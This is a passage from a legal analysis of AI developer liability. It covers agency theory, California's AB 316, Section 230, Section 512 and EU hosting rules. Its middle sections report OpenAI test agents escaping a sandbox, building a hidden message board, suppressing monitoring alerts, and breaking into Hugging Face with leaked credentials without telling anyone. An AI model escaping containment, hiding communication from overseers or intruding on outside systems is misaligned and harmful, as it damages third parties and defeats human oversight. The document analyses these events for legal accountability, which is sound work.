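A supplier can also be directly liable if a deployer delegates a decision to it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it, got none of them, and alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. The judge contrasted this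 with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants without delegating any decision to its maker. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated.

The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a corporation, not its software, which avoids the problem of suing a program. The reasoning also depends on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so it does not automatically extend to fraud or hacking.

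These two cases suggest how courts might divide responsibility among several parties. Suppose a travel agency builds a booking agent on a developer's model, and a customer asks the agent for the cheapest room in Chicago. The agent finds a hotel employee's password online and uses it to get the staff rate. The customer made an ordinary request and should owe nothing. The agency gave the agent a web browser without limiting which accounts it could log in to. The developer trained a model that would use a stolen password, and may have known this from testing.

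If the customer had instead told the agent to use any password it could find, the customer would be a primary wrongdoer. The hotel could then also bring secondary claims against the agency and the developer, but it would have to show that these companies knew about the theft and meant to help. The less the user did wrong, the more the case depends on how careful the companies themselves were.

### California removes one defense

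California has barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone sued over an AI system that they built, altered or used. Such a defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers developers, deployers and anyone who retrains an open-weight model. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings, whatever its level of autonomy.

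The law bars a defense but does not itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff still needs a claim such as breach of the state's general duty to use ordinary care, which an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee discusses alongside the law. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, calls it a simple but powerful guardrail in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

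Defendants also keep their other defenses. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which ones, according to a floor analysis published by the California Legislature. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The travel agency and the developer could therefore each argue that the other was partly at fault, but neither could blame the model.

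A developer is barred from arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and the two defenses can be hard to tell apart. Test results are likely to decide whether the second defense succeeds. A developer whose agents had escaped during earlier tests would struggle to call the next escape unforeseeable. A developer that had never tested for escapes could make the argument more easily, unless the court judged it by what a careful developer would have found.

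### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any user asking them to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a detailed account of the first plaintiff's allegations, much of it drawn from OpenAI's own technical report and an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit.

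OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the classifiers (filters) that stop its released models from doing high-risk hacking. The agents were not supposed to have internet access and could reach only an internal copy of Artifactory, a software tool. They turned the tool into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by May 26, and took administrator control of the tool on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later. The agents soon built another message board.

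On July 10 and 11, agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal more credentials. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Some agents had described the conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", but none tried to notify a human.

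Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, by the state's figures, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days.

Early descriptions made the escape look much more sudden. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's analysis from early August, dated the agents' discovery of a way out to July 9, two days before the breach. If agents actually reached the internet by May 26, OpenAI had more than six weeks in which better monitoring could have caught them.

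### Hacking laws still require someone who knew

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 on the most obvious claim, that the company broke California's computer crime statute. The statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

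LASST relies on AB 316, which should stop OpenAI from arguing that it is innocent because the AI acted alone. But LASST still has to prove knowledge, which AB 316 does not establish. LASST must either persuade the court to treat an agent's reasoning as the company's own knowledge, which would be a large step, or show that someone at OpenAI knew about the access or deliberately avoided learning of it.

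The July 5 shutdown could help LASST, because OpenAI had apparently noticed that something was wrong before it resumed the tests. If OpenAI had noticed nothing, LASST would have a weaker case under the hacking statute, even though the public would have been in more danger.

LASST must also show that the attack injured LASST itself. It points to dozens of staff hours spent briefing regulators and the public. It seeks court orders rather than damages. OpenAI told WIRED that the suit is "completely without merit".

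Federal law has a similar gap. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to measure intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an AI system causes the intrusion. They suggest using a provision on recklessness, because OpenAI ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside. But that provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still need to show intentional access, and OpenAI apparently meant its agents to stay inside the test.

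The 1991 precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limitation. Robert Morris wrote a program to spread to other people's computers, and it did far more damage than he expected. The court upheld his conviction, but he had intended the unauthorized access. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the reported acts would probably have broken the American statute if a human had committed them, but finds the legal position harder because no individual operator directed them.

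### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, with two claims that do not require a human hacker. One is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with public safety or other common rights. The other is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Both are theories of direct liability, so the state does not have to prove that a user or an agent committed a separate wrong. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the attack.

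The state relies partly on what OpenAI knew. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could act deceptively and destructively to complete a task. It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless removed the models' safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

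The state relies just as much on what OpenAI failed to notice. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

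The allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs helps the state either way. If OpenAI saw the signs and continued, it was reckless, and if it missed them, its monitoring was inadequate for tests it knew to be dangerous. The allegation would be strange under a knowledge rule, because a company that missed the signs would have a defense.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and later OpenAI research suggesting that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Publishing such findings helps other developers, so a court should be careful about treating them as admissions. But the state also accuses OpenAI of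 withholding details of other incidents from investigators, and a ruling that rewarded secrecy would be worse.

OpenAI replied that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

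The point about other labs is a weak legal defense, because American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless. The point works better as an argument about fairness and the choice of remedy. If every leading developer has the same problem, an order against one will protect the public less than a rule for all.

The nuisance claim has weaknesses. Hugging Face is a private company, so breaking into its servers is not obviously an injury to the public. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next, and points to other incidents involving public websites and foreign health data. The state must also show that OpenAI knew of the danger. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability against lead paint makers because they had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous.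 That case required knowledge of a general danger, which OpenAI could have had from its own test results even if nobody at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face as it happened.

The unfair competition claim may be easier to prove, at least where it concerns OpenAI's assurances that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. As in Florida's suit over ChatGPT, a company could reduce this risk by promising less. But California also challenges the testing itself as an unfair practice, and promising less would not protect a company from that claim.

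The penalties depend on how a court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each of the 17,600 hostile actions counted, they would total $88 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the challenged practices and change how it tests models, which could cost far more.

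### Watching a test and reviewing it afterward

When an agent attacks someone during a developer's own test, the developer has chosen the model, task, containment and amount of monitoring. There is no user to blame, and AB 316 prevents the developer from blaming the AI. Under negligence law, the developer is therefore at fault for poor monitoring. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta making the same point: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

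Suppose a developer's agents would escape from tests ten times a year and cause $5 million of harm each time. Monitoring the tests as they run costs $2 million a year and stops eight of the escapes. Without monitoring, only three of the ten victims can trace the attack to the developer. With monitoring, the developer's records identify both remaining attacks.

| Rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring |
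|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if monitoring counts as reasonable care | $15m | $2m |
| Strict liability | $15m | $12m |
| Liability only for attacks the developer knew about and failed to stop | $0 | $2m to $12m |

Developers are better off monitoring under both negligence and strict liability, even though monitoring makes the remaining attacks easier to trace. They are not better off monitoring under the knowledge rule, which is one reason California's theories give them a better incentive than LASST's hacking claim does.

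Monitoring also lets a developer stop an attack before it spreads. The agents took less than 13 hours to gain broad access to Hugging Face, so an alert within the first hour could have prevented most of the damage. Under negligence or strict liability, the developer pays for the additional harm if nobody acts on the alert.

The incentive to review old tests is much weaker. After OpenAI disclosed its attack, Anthropic examined records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three had not detected the intrusion. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet. If each intrusion had caused $5 million of harm, the review would have raised the company's exposure from $5 million to $15 million without undoing any of the harm.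 The review could still prevent a repetition, and that may be worth more than the added $10 million of exposure, but a developer that expected to find only old, isolated mistakes would have a financial reason not to look. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

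To find out whether a model can hack, a developer has to turn off the filters that would make it refuse to try. If courts treated turning off the filters as negligent in itself, developers might run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. It would be better for courts to require stronger containment and closer monitoring whenever the filters are off. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the test. Such a record would protect a developer that took the risk seriously, but it would be damaging evidence against one that wrote down the danger and ran the test anyway.

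## Do statutes protect developers that monitor and filter?

In 1995 a New York court held an online service responsible for a user's post, partly because the service moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Act. Congress and the European Union have passed other laws that protect some online companies when they look for illegal material. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for companies that carry what other people write, so a developer whose model writes the text may not qualify.

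### The penalty for moderating

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of a gossip newsletter sued CompuServe, an early online service, alleging that a competing newsletter contained false statements. Another company had uploaded the competing newsletter to CompuServe's system, and CompuServe did not review it first. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), an overview for Congress, explains that such distributors are liable for a libel only if they knew or had reason to know about it. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

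In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage sued another online service, Prodigy, over message-board posts that accused the brokerage of fraud. Prodigy screened posts with software, and its "Board Leaders" removed messages that broke its rules. It had likened itself to a newspaper, according to the opinion as posted on Issues in Internet Law. The judge held that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, which can be liable for a libel as if it had written the words itself. Prodigy objected that it could not read every message before posting it, but the judge replied that exercising control had been its "conscious choice".

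The Cato Institute calls the result of these two cases the "moderator's dilemma". Suppose users post 100 libels a month on a company's message board, and a moderator would catch 90 of them. If the company used a moderator, it could be liable for the remaining ten, but if it didn't, it would be liable for none unless it had reason to know about them.

### How Section 230 removed the penalty

Section 230 has two main protections. Subsection (c)(1) mainly protects an online service that leaves a post up, by barring courts from treating the service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for taking a post down, if it acts voluntarily and in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. The congressional report on the final bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as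 a decision the section would overrule.

The Fourth Circuit extended the first protection in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Someone had posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received threatening calls. He argued that America Online was at least a distributor, like CompuServe, and so became liable once he told it about the posts. The court disagreed, reasoning partly that such a rule would discourage screening, because a service that investigated posts would learn about more libels and face more claims.

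When protection continues after a service learns of a wrong, the service faces no penalty for monitoring but gets no reward for it either. If Section 230 covered the 1,000 frauds in the earlier example, monitoring would cost the developer $2 million and save it nothing in damages, the same result as under the intent rule.

Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so it gives developers no defense in the suits over song lyrics, movie characters and news articles. It also leaves federal criminal law and some sex-trafficking claims in place.

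### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Subsection (c)(1) applies only to information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose protection for content it helped to write. Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

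The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how courts have applied this test. Section 230 protected Roommates.com for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools it had designed to sort listings by sex and sexual orientation. It did not protect Accusearch, which sold confidential telephone records, because the company had paid researchers to obtain them. It did protect Google when an automatically shortened search result seemed to connect a man with a case of child indecency, because Google had only removed spaces and changed the font.

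A chatbot usually contributes much more than Google did. When a fraudster asks for an email that appears to come from a bank, the model writes the sentences that fool the bookkeeper. Jess Miers, a commentator on internet law, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT should still be protected because it responds only to users' prompts and draws on text that other people wrote. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered, but people are still responsible for the libels they compose.

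Miers has a better argument when the user supplies the harmful part. If the fraudster pastes in a finished scam email and asks the model to correct the spelling, the model has contributed nothing to the deception. At the other extreme, a model that invents a criminal record for someone has created the whole libel. A ruling about the data broker LiveRamp also suggests that compiling other people's information can count as creating something new. According to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the court treated LiveRamp as a provider of the dossiers it sold, even though some material in its marketplace came from users.

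### Can improving a model cost a developer its protection?

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that Section 230 would cover some model designs but not others. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine and would probably be protected. Its developer could still be responsible for presenting a quotation in a misleading context. For example, when asked what to do during a seizure, one system quoted a medical website's list of what not to do. A system that retrieves pages and paraphrases them is a harder case, because it can add false statements that are not in its sources. A model that generates its own text freely will rarely qualify for protection.

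How a developer improves its model also matters. A developer that hires contractors to write better answers and trains the model on them looks more like a company producing its own speech. If it relies on ratings from ordinary users instead, more of the material comes from other people.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that the law may again punish developers for intervening. A developer might be immune if its tool quotes a forum post encouraging suicide. If the developer trains the tool to write its own, more careful answer, it may lose that immunity and become liable when an answer causes harm.

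The argument is strongest for search tools that could realistically limit themselves to quotation. The leading chatbots already write their own answers, and their developers train them on material the companies commissioned, so they probably have little protection left to lose by adding another safeguard. Quoting more would also increase their exposure to copyright claims.

Henderson and colleagues suggest solving the problem with subsection (c)(2), which they would read to mean that a developer should not face greater liability for trying in good faith to remove false speech. The wording gives this reading some support because (c)(2), unlike (c)(1), does not require the material to come from someone else. Baughman replies that the subsection assumes a platform is moderating other people's content.

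Even the broader reading would leave much of a developer's risk in place. Subsection (c)(2) bars liability "on account of" restricting material, so it would defeat a suit by a user whose account the developer had banned or whose request a filter had wrongly refused. But the defrauded firm would be suing over an email that the filter missed. It is not clear that the subsection would stop the firm from using the filter's logs to prove what the developer knew.

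### What courts have decided since 2025

Most suits over chatbots have gone forward without a ruling on Section 230. A mother sued Character Technologies in Florida after her teenage son, who used its Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The company did not raise Section 230 as a defense, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2025). The judge let the case proceed because the company plausibly owed users a duty of care.

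Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that plaintiffs are increasingly challenging how chatbots work rather than what the companies publish. Safeguards can help a developer in such cases even without a special statute. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim over false statements ChatGPT had made about him. The court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and treated the company's extensive work to reduce false answers as evidence that it had not been negligent.

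Section 230 protection can depend heavily on who wrote the content, as two rulings by the same judge on March 24, 2026 show. Both cases concerned Facebook advertisements that scammers had used to promote Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had written some of the false statements. The judge let that case continue, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the language, it was "still the creation of Meta".

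*Bouck* also shows how automated review can count against a company. The judge thought that even a quick look at the advertisements would have raised suspicion. Meta answered that software, not people, had reviewed them. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reply: "It was Meta's decision to use technological review tools to screen ads". The post objects that the judge never seriously considered when a company knows what its software has scanned. If a company were taken to know about every file its filter scanned, a weak filter could leave it worse off than no filter.

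Meta won *Bouck* in June on other grounds. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the plaintiffs were in effect alleging that it had misled investors, and a federal securities statute barred them from bringing that claim under state law. Another judge reached the same result in two related cases in July.

In August the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful in practice, even for companies that qualify for its protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, explains that a company can no longer appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses to apply the section, so it may have to go through discovery before it can appeal. A Techdirt article objects that early dismissal was the section's main benefit. A developer whose claim to protection is uncertain therefore has less reason to design its product around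 that claim.

The question of authorship may come up again in suits over xAI's Grok. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reports that three Tennessee teenagers allege Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Their case for treating xAI as a creator of the material looks strong, because they supplied none of the sexual content and the user supplied only a request and a photograph.

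Congress has not settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 in 2023, but Fortune reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to it. In 2025, Hawley still wanted to repeal the whole section. Repeal would change little for chatbots that Section 230 already doesn't cover, but it could bring back the moderator's dilemma for services that carry users' posts.

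Section 230 is also unlikely to protect developers from claims over what their AI agents do or claims that they failed to warn someone. OpenAI's agents were not publishing anyone's information when they broke into Hugging Face. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modeling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit any post. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can make a similar argument about OpenAI's failure to call the police.

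### The copyright safe harbor

Congress passed a separate safe harbor for copyright in 1998. Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects services that transmit material, store temporary copies, host users' files or link to other sites. A company that hosts users' files must meet four main conditions:

- It reasonably implements a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.
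- It does not know that particular material infringes, and is not aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. If it learns of either, it removes the material quickly.
- It removes material quickly after receiving a valid notice from the copyright owner.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

Courts expect companies to enforce their termination policies. In a 2018 case brought by the music company BMG, the Fourth Circuit held that Cox lost the safe harbor because it routinely reconnected subscribers after terminating their service.

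The second condition creates a risk for companies that look for infringement. Lawyers call facts that make infringement apparent "red flags". In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that a red flag must concern specific material. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material, but that general knowledge did not disqualify the company from the safe harbor. The court was more troubled by a report from one of YouTube's founders, who had listed well-known shows that were still on the site and recommended removing the most blatant material. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled for YouTube again in 2013.

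The founder's report was the kind of voluntary check lawmakers might want, but it gave Viacom its best evidence. Section 512 does not require a service to monitor, and a founder who had never looked would have left no such record. However, as Henderson and colleagues note, willful blindness can still count as knowledge under section 512.

Human review can also put the safe harbor at risk. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), moderators of a celebrity gossip forum had approved only about a third of user submissions. The Ninth Circuit held that if the moderators were acting for LiveJournal, the photographs might not have been stored at the direction of users, which the safe harbor requires. The Second Circuit was more lenient toward Vimeo in 2025. It held that employees did not acquire red-flag knowledge just by watching videos that contained famous songs, because they could not be expected to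 know whether a song was licensed or its use was fair.

A company that promptly removes what it finds is still much better off under Section 512 than under a pure knowledge rule. Suppose the 1,000 wrongs in the earlier example were infringing user-uploaded files. If the company found 600 of them, including 200 that had already caused harm, it could keep its protection for all 600 by removing them promptly. Monitoring would then cost it $2 million rather than $12 million.

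### Why Section 512 fits model outputs poorly

Section 512 protects a host that stores material "at the direction of a user". A developer can plausibly claim this protection when a user uploads a novel to a hosted chatbot's file storage. The protection is harder to claim when a user asks for song lyrics and the model writes them, because the developer's system supplied the lyrics. The protection for transmission is no easier to claim, because it requires that the provider neither choose the material nor change its content.

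Takedown notices also work badly for text that a model generates anew each time because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, there may be nothing to take down. Deleting one saved conversation would not stop the model from giving the same lyrics to someone else. To prevent that, the developer would need a filter, which Section 512 does not require. Notices work better for an image a user saved to a public gallery, although the copyright owner could still argue that the developer made it.

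A developer could still want this safe harbor as a defense against direct or vicarious claims, although Justice Sotomayor warned that *Cox* had left it without a purpose. But the test for vicarious liability closely resembles the safe harbor's condition about profit and control, so a developer that loses on one may lose on the other.

### Reporting child sexual abuse material

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it. Since 2024, a provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

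The statute does not require providers to search for the material. One reason is that if it did, a defendant could argue that the provider had acted for the government and unconstitutionally searched without a warrant. A court might then exclude the evidence.

A provider that never scans therefore has fewer reports to make. But scanning costs much less than it would if providers owed damages for what they knew. A provider can satisfy the law by reporting what it finds, and a companion statute protects it from most claims over the report unless it acted maliciously or recklessly. The protection covers only the reporting, so a victim could still sue an AI company over a model that made the image.

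Some chatbots may not count as providers under this law. Its definitions come from the same body of federal law that Judge Corley found OpenAI had not shown to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic report such material anyway.

### How Europe came to protect voluntary checks

Under the original European rules, a company could lose its protection from liability by becoming too involved with its users' material. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a case about sales of counterfeit and unauthorized cosmetics, the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could not use the exemption for hosting services if it had played an "active role" that gave it knowledge or control of the offers, for example by promoting them or improving their presentation. A neutral host could also lose the exemption if it learned of facts, including through its own investigations, that would have revealed the illegality to a careful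 business.

The court reduced the risk of monitoring in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned music on YouTube and books on a file-sharing service. It held that YouTube did not play an active role merely by using technology to detect infringing videos. It also held that a platform may itself infringe copyright if it knows or ought to know that users are generally sharing infringing material and does not use the technical measures expected of a careful operator.

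This is close to the opposite of the American rule after *Cox*. Knowing about infringement and installing no filter does not make an American platform contributorily liable, but a European platform in the same position may be directly liable. EU copyright law has since imposed more detailed duties on large platforms that share users' uploads.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in 2024, explicitly protects services that monitor for illegal material. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for a user's illegal material if it does not know about the material or removes it quickly after learning of it. Under Article 7, the service does not lose that exemption solely because it looks for such material voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

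Suppose a host scans its users' files and its software flags 1,000 of them. Under Article 7, the scan alone does not end the host's exemption. But if an employee confirms that one file is illegal and leaves it up, the host loses its exemption for that file. The host therefore has a reason to act on what it finds, but it could avoid that obligation by not scanning.

### Russmedia and the limits of the exemption

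*Russmedia* (December 2025) showed that the hosting exemption does not cover every kind of claim. Someone had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was jointly responsible with the advertiser for the woman's personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Before publishing advertisements with sensitive personal data, a marketplace must identify them and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's consent. It cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. In practice, the marketplace must screen advertisements in advance, even though EU law forbids a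 general duty to monitor.

The ruling gives marketplaces a strong reason to filter, because removing an advertisement promptly is no longer enough to avoid liability. It could also lead them to reject lawful advertisements that they can't verify cheaply. The decision is harder to apply to a private chatbot conversation, because Russmedia published the advertisement to everyone. A developer that let users publish AI-generated profiles of other people would be in a position closer to Russmedia's.

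### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided and asked the service to store. A chatbot provider does this with uploaded files and saved prompts. It probably also does this with conversations that users publish, at least for the parts the users wrote.

A model's answers are much harder to fit within the definition, because the information comes from the provider's own system. If a user asks for a biography and the answer includes a made-up criminal conviction, the user did not provide that information. The better reading is that a chatbot service counts as a host for some of what it stores, but not for the text it generates. The Munich court's decision to hold OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers is consistent with this reading.

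That reading also limits Article 7, which only preserves exemptions that a company would otherwise have. If a developer has no hosting exemption for an answer, it gains nothing from a rule that it won't lose the exemption by monitoring.

| Law | Does it require monitoring? | Does it protect monitoring? | What happens once the company knows? | Does it protect text the model writes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
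| Section 230(c)(1) | No | Yes | Protection continues | Probably not |
| Section 230(c)(2) | No | Yes, for good-faith blocking and bans | Protection continues | Disputed |
| Section 512, for hosts | No | Partly, since reviewers may find red flags | It must remove the material or lose protection | Rarely |
| Section 2258A and its companion | No | Yes, for most claims over reports | It must report or risk a fine | No |
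| Digital Services Act, for hosts | No general duty | Yes, if diligent and in good faith | It must remove the material or lose protection for it | Probably not |
| EU privacy law after *Russmedia* | Yes, for advertisements with sensitive data | No | The hosting exemption does not apply | No |

These laws remove most of the penalty for monitoring the files and posts that users supply. Section 512 and the Digital Services Act also give a company a legal reason to act on what it finds, because it can keep its protection by removing the material. Section 230 gives no such reason, and except under *Russmedia*, none of these laws gives a company much reason to start monitoring.

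Statutes give a developer much less protection for text its own model writes. It must usually rely on the ordinary rules of negligence, aiding and abetting, and copyright, under which its monitoring records may be evidence against it. Its most useful statutory protection may be against claims by users whose requests it blocked or whose accounts it closed. That protection keeps the legal risk of strict filters and bans low, but it gives the developer little reason to avoid blocking lawful requests.

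## How have companies changed their safeguards in response to liability?

Since 1999, companies facing claims over their users' conduct have built filters, designed systems they could not supervise, removed lawful material and shut down services. Most of the evidence comes from copyright. It usually shows what a company did after a lawsuit or a new statute, but rarely what it would have done otherwise.

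### File sharing after Napster

When the courts ordered Napster to police its index in 2001, it built filters that blocked songs by file name. Users evaded them by misspelling the names, and Napster then adopted software that recognized the audio. Napster reported that its newest filter was more than 99% effective, but the trial judge kept the service shut down because some infringing songs still got through. It never reopened in its original form.

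Grokster and StreamCast, whose services replaced Napster, had much less to police because neither company had a central index from which it could delete a song. Grokster's software used "supernodes", users' computers that temporarily handled the indexing for other users. StreamCast's used Gnutella, a network that passed each search request from one user's computer to the next.

The move to decentralized file sharing looks like an attempt to escape liability based on control, but the timing is ambiguous. Gnutella appeared in March 2000, three months after the record companies sued Napster and almost a year before the appeals court ruled against Napster. Decentralized networks were also cheaper to run because, as the Supreme Court noted in *Grokster*, they do not need costly central servers. The encryption in *Aimster* is better evidence that a company chose to know less. It kept the operator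 from seeing which songs people were copying, but the operator still had to pay for a central service.

### YouTube's filter

YouTube kept control of its service and built a filter. Viacom sued it for $1 billion in March 2007, and later that year YouTube launched Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with reference files that copyright owners supply. YouTube says it has invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" in its copyright tools. In the second half of 2023, Content ID automatically generated just over a billion claims, while copyright owners used it to make 3.7 million by hand. A related system blocked more than four million attempts to upload copies of videos that YouTube had already removed.

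Content ID accounted for 99.43% of copyright actions on YouTube in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

The lawsuit probably contributed to this investment, but it cannot fully explain why YouTube kept expanding the system. By 2013, YouTube had won again in the trial court, and Content ID had also become a way to make money. A copyright owner who finds a match can leave the video up and collect the advertising revenue, which lets YouTube keep the video and its audience. TorrentFreak reports that owners chose this for more than 90% of claims.

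AI developers can copy this arrangement for songs and movie characters, but not for fraud or violence, whose victims do not want a share of the revenue. The technology is also harder to transfer, because a lyrics filter compares an answer with a list of known songs, and a phishing email that a model has just written has no known original to compare it with.

Content ID's accuracy is hard to judge from complaints. People disputed only 0.42% of its automatic claims in the second half of 2023, or about 4.2 million. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the low rate hides errors because video creators fear losing their channels if they dispute a claim. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested the system by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. They found the technology advanced and contrasted it with the institutional arrangements around it. Even a perfect match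 can produce a wrongful claim if the person who supplied the reference file does not own the music.

### How many takedown requests are mistaken?

Ignoring a valid copyright notice can cost a host up to $150,000 a work, so Hamdani's analysis predicts that hosts will remove too much.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) provides the best-known evidence. It randomly sampled more than 108 million takedown requests that companies had submitted to a public archive over six months, mostly to Google's web search. Researchers compared each sampled request with the material it targeted.

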